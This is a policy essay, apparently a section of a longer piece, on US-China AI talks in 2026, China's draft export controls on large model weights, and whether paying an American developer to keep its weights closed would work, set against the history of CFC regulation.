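At their White House summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They also agreed to an exchange that the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before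 release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither government announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue.

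None of the reported topics concerns publishing model weights. Sharing testing methods could still help later, since any agreement on weights would need a common way to decide which models are dangerous. So far the two governments have promised to talk about testing, and neither has offered to withhold anything.

Trump's position is unclear. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that he told a reporter that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes". But VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". He might accept similar national rules in the US and China more easily than a treaty.

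A dispute over chips could disrupt the talks. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the United States restricted foreign companies' remote use of advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs out in January.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), covers 23 AI technologies. It would prohibit exports of six of these and restrict exports of the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm.

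For large models, the restriction would apply to the weights, important checkpoints, source code and design, along with techniques for faster training and use. A developer would need a licence to export these if its model met any one of three tests:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, safety or number of users.

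No Chinese model had crossed the first threshold by late October, but ChinaTalk counts four above the second, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. More will follow, since Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The top-ten test could cover much smaller models, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian research institute ASPI, points out that Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, but the ministries haven't named the rankings they would use.

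The draft would still leave Chinese developers largely free to publish. The controls would not apply to technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The ministry promises "automatic licences" for restricted AI technology that a developer wants to publish as open source. According to the state news agency Xinhua (2026), the ministry says developers could generally export as soon as they had filed a report.

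Nobody outside the ministry knows how automatic these licences would be. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for them in technology exports. It has used them for imported goods since 2004, usually with a wait of ten working days. He expects the ministry mostly to monitor open releases, because openness is central to the leadership's AI strategy, but he adds that officials could later use the licences to delay or block releases.

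The draft treats open publication more leniently than some private deals. Alibaba could apply for an automatic licence to publish a restricted model's weights, but it would probably need an ordinary licence to supply them only to a foreign cloud company. Foreign customers could keep using the model through an app or an API without any export licence.

The automatic licences cover only restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. The prohibited list includes AI that generates malicious code and evades detection, if it passes certain performance tests and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Officials could apparently use this entry to stop the release of a model with strong hacking skills. It is unclear whether the entry covers general-purpose models or only software built for attacks.

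Chinese exporters have had to register certain deals since 16 October, when the rules were still in draft. They must do so before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. The ministry can extend the requirement to other situations. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that imposed registration at the draft stage, and thinks Beijing wants better information before it decides what to license.

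The draft's list of situations doesn't include publishing weights, but the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system that makes models run faster. Software like this might itself need a licence under the draft.

The public comment period closed on 15 November. Five days later, the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), still described the additions as proposals, with some details of the easier procedures unpublished. Until MOFCOM issues the final list, developers have a reason to publish quickly, since technology that is already public would stay outside the controls.

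### Restraint by command

If Beijing used these rules to keep a model closed, it would order the developer to comply and pay it nothing. A Chinese firm in M's position would lose the $400 million it had hoped to gain from publishing. The state would not need to estimate that sum, and it would waste no money on firms that planned to stay closed anyway. The rules would also cover every Chinese developer at once.

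Moving abroad might not free a firm from the rule. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities still had the deal reversed. ChinaTalk expects the new controls to give the authorities another way to stop such deals.

How much this reduces leakage depends on how officials handle the licences. If they took ten working days to process each one, a Chinese model due in month 4 would appear about two weeks later, and M's promise would gain four and a half months instead of four. If they refused licences for the strongest models, the foreign release in the first two cases would not happen, and the result would be close to the third case. American taxpayers would still be paying M to stay closed, even though Beijing would not be paying its own developers to do so.

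Washington couldn't rely on Beijing to keep withholding approval for releases. Beijing could decide on its own to approve them again, perhaps to win customers or respond to new chip controls. Beijing also wouldn't control developers such as Mistral in France.

From a safety standpoint, Beijing might also withhold the wrong models. MOFCOM says it wants to keep attack tools away from criminals and other non-state groups, but ChinaTalk reads the controls on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property. The AI entries in Akin's summary include no test for help with biological weapons. A separate entry bans exporting techniques for modifying dangerous pathogens, but a small AI model skilled in biology might fall outside both that entry and the AI ones. Chinese controls could therefore reduce leakage for large commercial models without closing the gap that worries Amodei most.

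### Domestic measures as a route to a treaty

MacCarthy, the Georgetown academic who wants the US government to review open and closed models alike, argues that parallel domestic safety reviews can substitute for a treaty or give a government leverage to negotiate one. The same argument could apply to promises to keep weights closed.

China's draft gives this idea some support. The commerce ministry's stated fears about attacks on infrastructure resemble those behind the American review of advanced models, and neither government needed a treaty before it acted. But so far, the American review reportedly leaves out open models, and the Chinese draft would license their release automatically. If both governments closed this gap, the result would be the third case, and a treaty would mainly serve to stop either side from reversing its policy.

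The argument about leverage is weaker. Suppose M's models are as capable as the best closed ones, and Washington tells Beijing that M will publish its weights unless Chinese developers keep theirs closed. Carrying out the threat would give Chinese laboratories a free American model, which Beijing might welcome. Beijing would mind only if it feared what criminals could do with the model more than it valued the help.

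When M's model is no better than the Chinese ones, the threat is even weaker, because American closure would withhold nothing that Chinese developers lack.

Washington could instead offer China more chips if Chinese firms keep their models closed. Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in making chips. But more chips would also help Chinese developers train stronger models, and Washington could make the offer whether or not M had signed anything. M's promise would help the negotiation modestly, because American diplomats could hardly ask Alibaba to withhold a model while Meta was free to publish its equivalent.

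### What happened with CFCs

Governments have restricted a dangerous product at home before reaching a treaty. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada and some Nordic countries adopted similar limits. The European Community made a smaller cut and capped its production capacity.

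These measures helped even though other countries kept producing CFCs. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount released worldwide, so each tonne Americans did not spray reduced the damage. World production fell for several years, then rose again as industry found more uses for the gases outside spray cans.

An American ban on releasing model weights would achieve much less than the American ban on CFCs did. Cutting CFC emissions in one country helps even if others keep emitting, but a single published model gives everyone the capability that other developers are withholding.

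The domestic limits didn't lead smoothly to a treaty either. In the early 1980s the United States and its allies wanted everyone to ban CFCs in spray cans, as they had done, while the Europeans wanted everyone to cap production capacity, as they had. Each side asked the other to bear most of the new cost, and the Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no binding limits on CFCs.

This changed after British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The following year an American industry group backed international limits, partly because its members feared that the US government would tighten the rules for them but not for their foreign competitors. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s and restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join.

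The industry's change of position is the part of this history most relevant to AI. A firm that loses money under a domestic rule has a reason to want its foreign rivals bound by the same rule. If Washington banned M from publishing, M might start lobbying for a treaty. If Washington instead paid M more than its release gap, M would have less reason to care what foreign firms did. Payment makes the domestic bargain easier to reach, but it may weaken the pressure for an international one.

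Trade restrictions would also be harder to enforce on model weights than on CFCs, because customs officers can stop a shipment of CFCs, but anyone with an internet connection can download a model from a country outside the agreement.

### Whether closure hands users to China

CSIS and the Brookings Institution, another Washington research centre, warn that closing American models would hand users and influence to Chinese ones. ChinaTalk observes that China's developers have already gained worldwide adoption and recognition by publishing their weights, though they gave up revenue to do so.

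Foreign governments have a particular reason to want weights they can keep, since the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 also cut off users in allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without their own frontier developers use open-weight models as part of their protection against another shutdown. If American firms stopped publishing strong open-weight models, most of the remaining options would be Chinese.

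Beijing is also courting these countries. MOFCOM promised more help with technology exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and said it supports developing countries in building their AI capabilities. A government that builds its public services on a Chinese model may later choose Chinese cloud services and technical standards.

The warning is most convincing in the second case, where M's model would have appeared alongside a Chinese one of equal strength. Keeping M's model closed gives the public no protection, and everyone who wants open weights has to use the Chinese model. In the first case the country gains four months of protection, but users who build on the Chinese release may not switch back when M is free to publish. In the third case the loss of influence is much smaller because users have no new Chinese model to choose, though they would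 still have older Chinese models and closed services from both countries.

Supporters of closure can reply that American firms also win users through closed services. Bessent believes America's best defence is for its laboratories to stay at the frontier, which doesn't require them to publish anything. He overstated his case when he told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 spying campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's closed coding agent against about 30 organisations.

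Chinese open models also carry some risk for foreign governments. Those governments can keep the copies they have already downloaded, but the October draft gives Beijing a way to withhold later versions. A country that wanted independence from both the United States and China would prefer open models from several places, and an American promise to stay closed would remove one source.

The government could reduce the loss by buying a narrow promise. If the promise covered only models that a test found to have dangerous capabilities, M could keep publishing the others, and foreign users would still have American weights for most work. An early-exit clause would also let M publish a covered model once a comparable Chinese one was available. But if M first had to give 30 days' notice while an independent laboratory compared the two, the Chinese model would have a month to attract users before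 M could respond.
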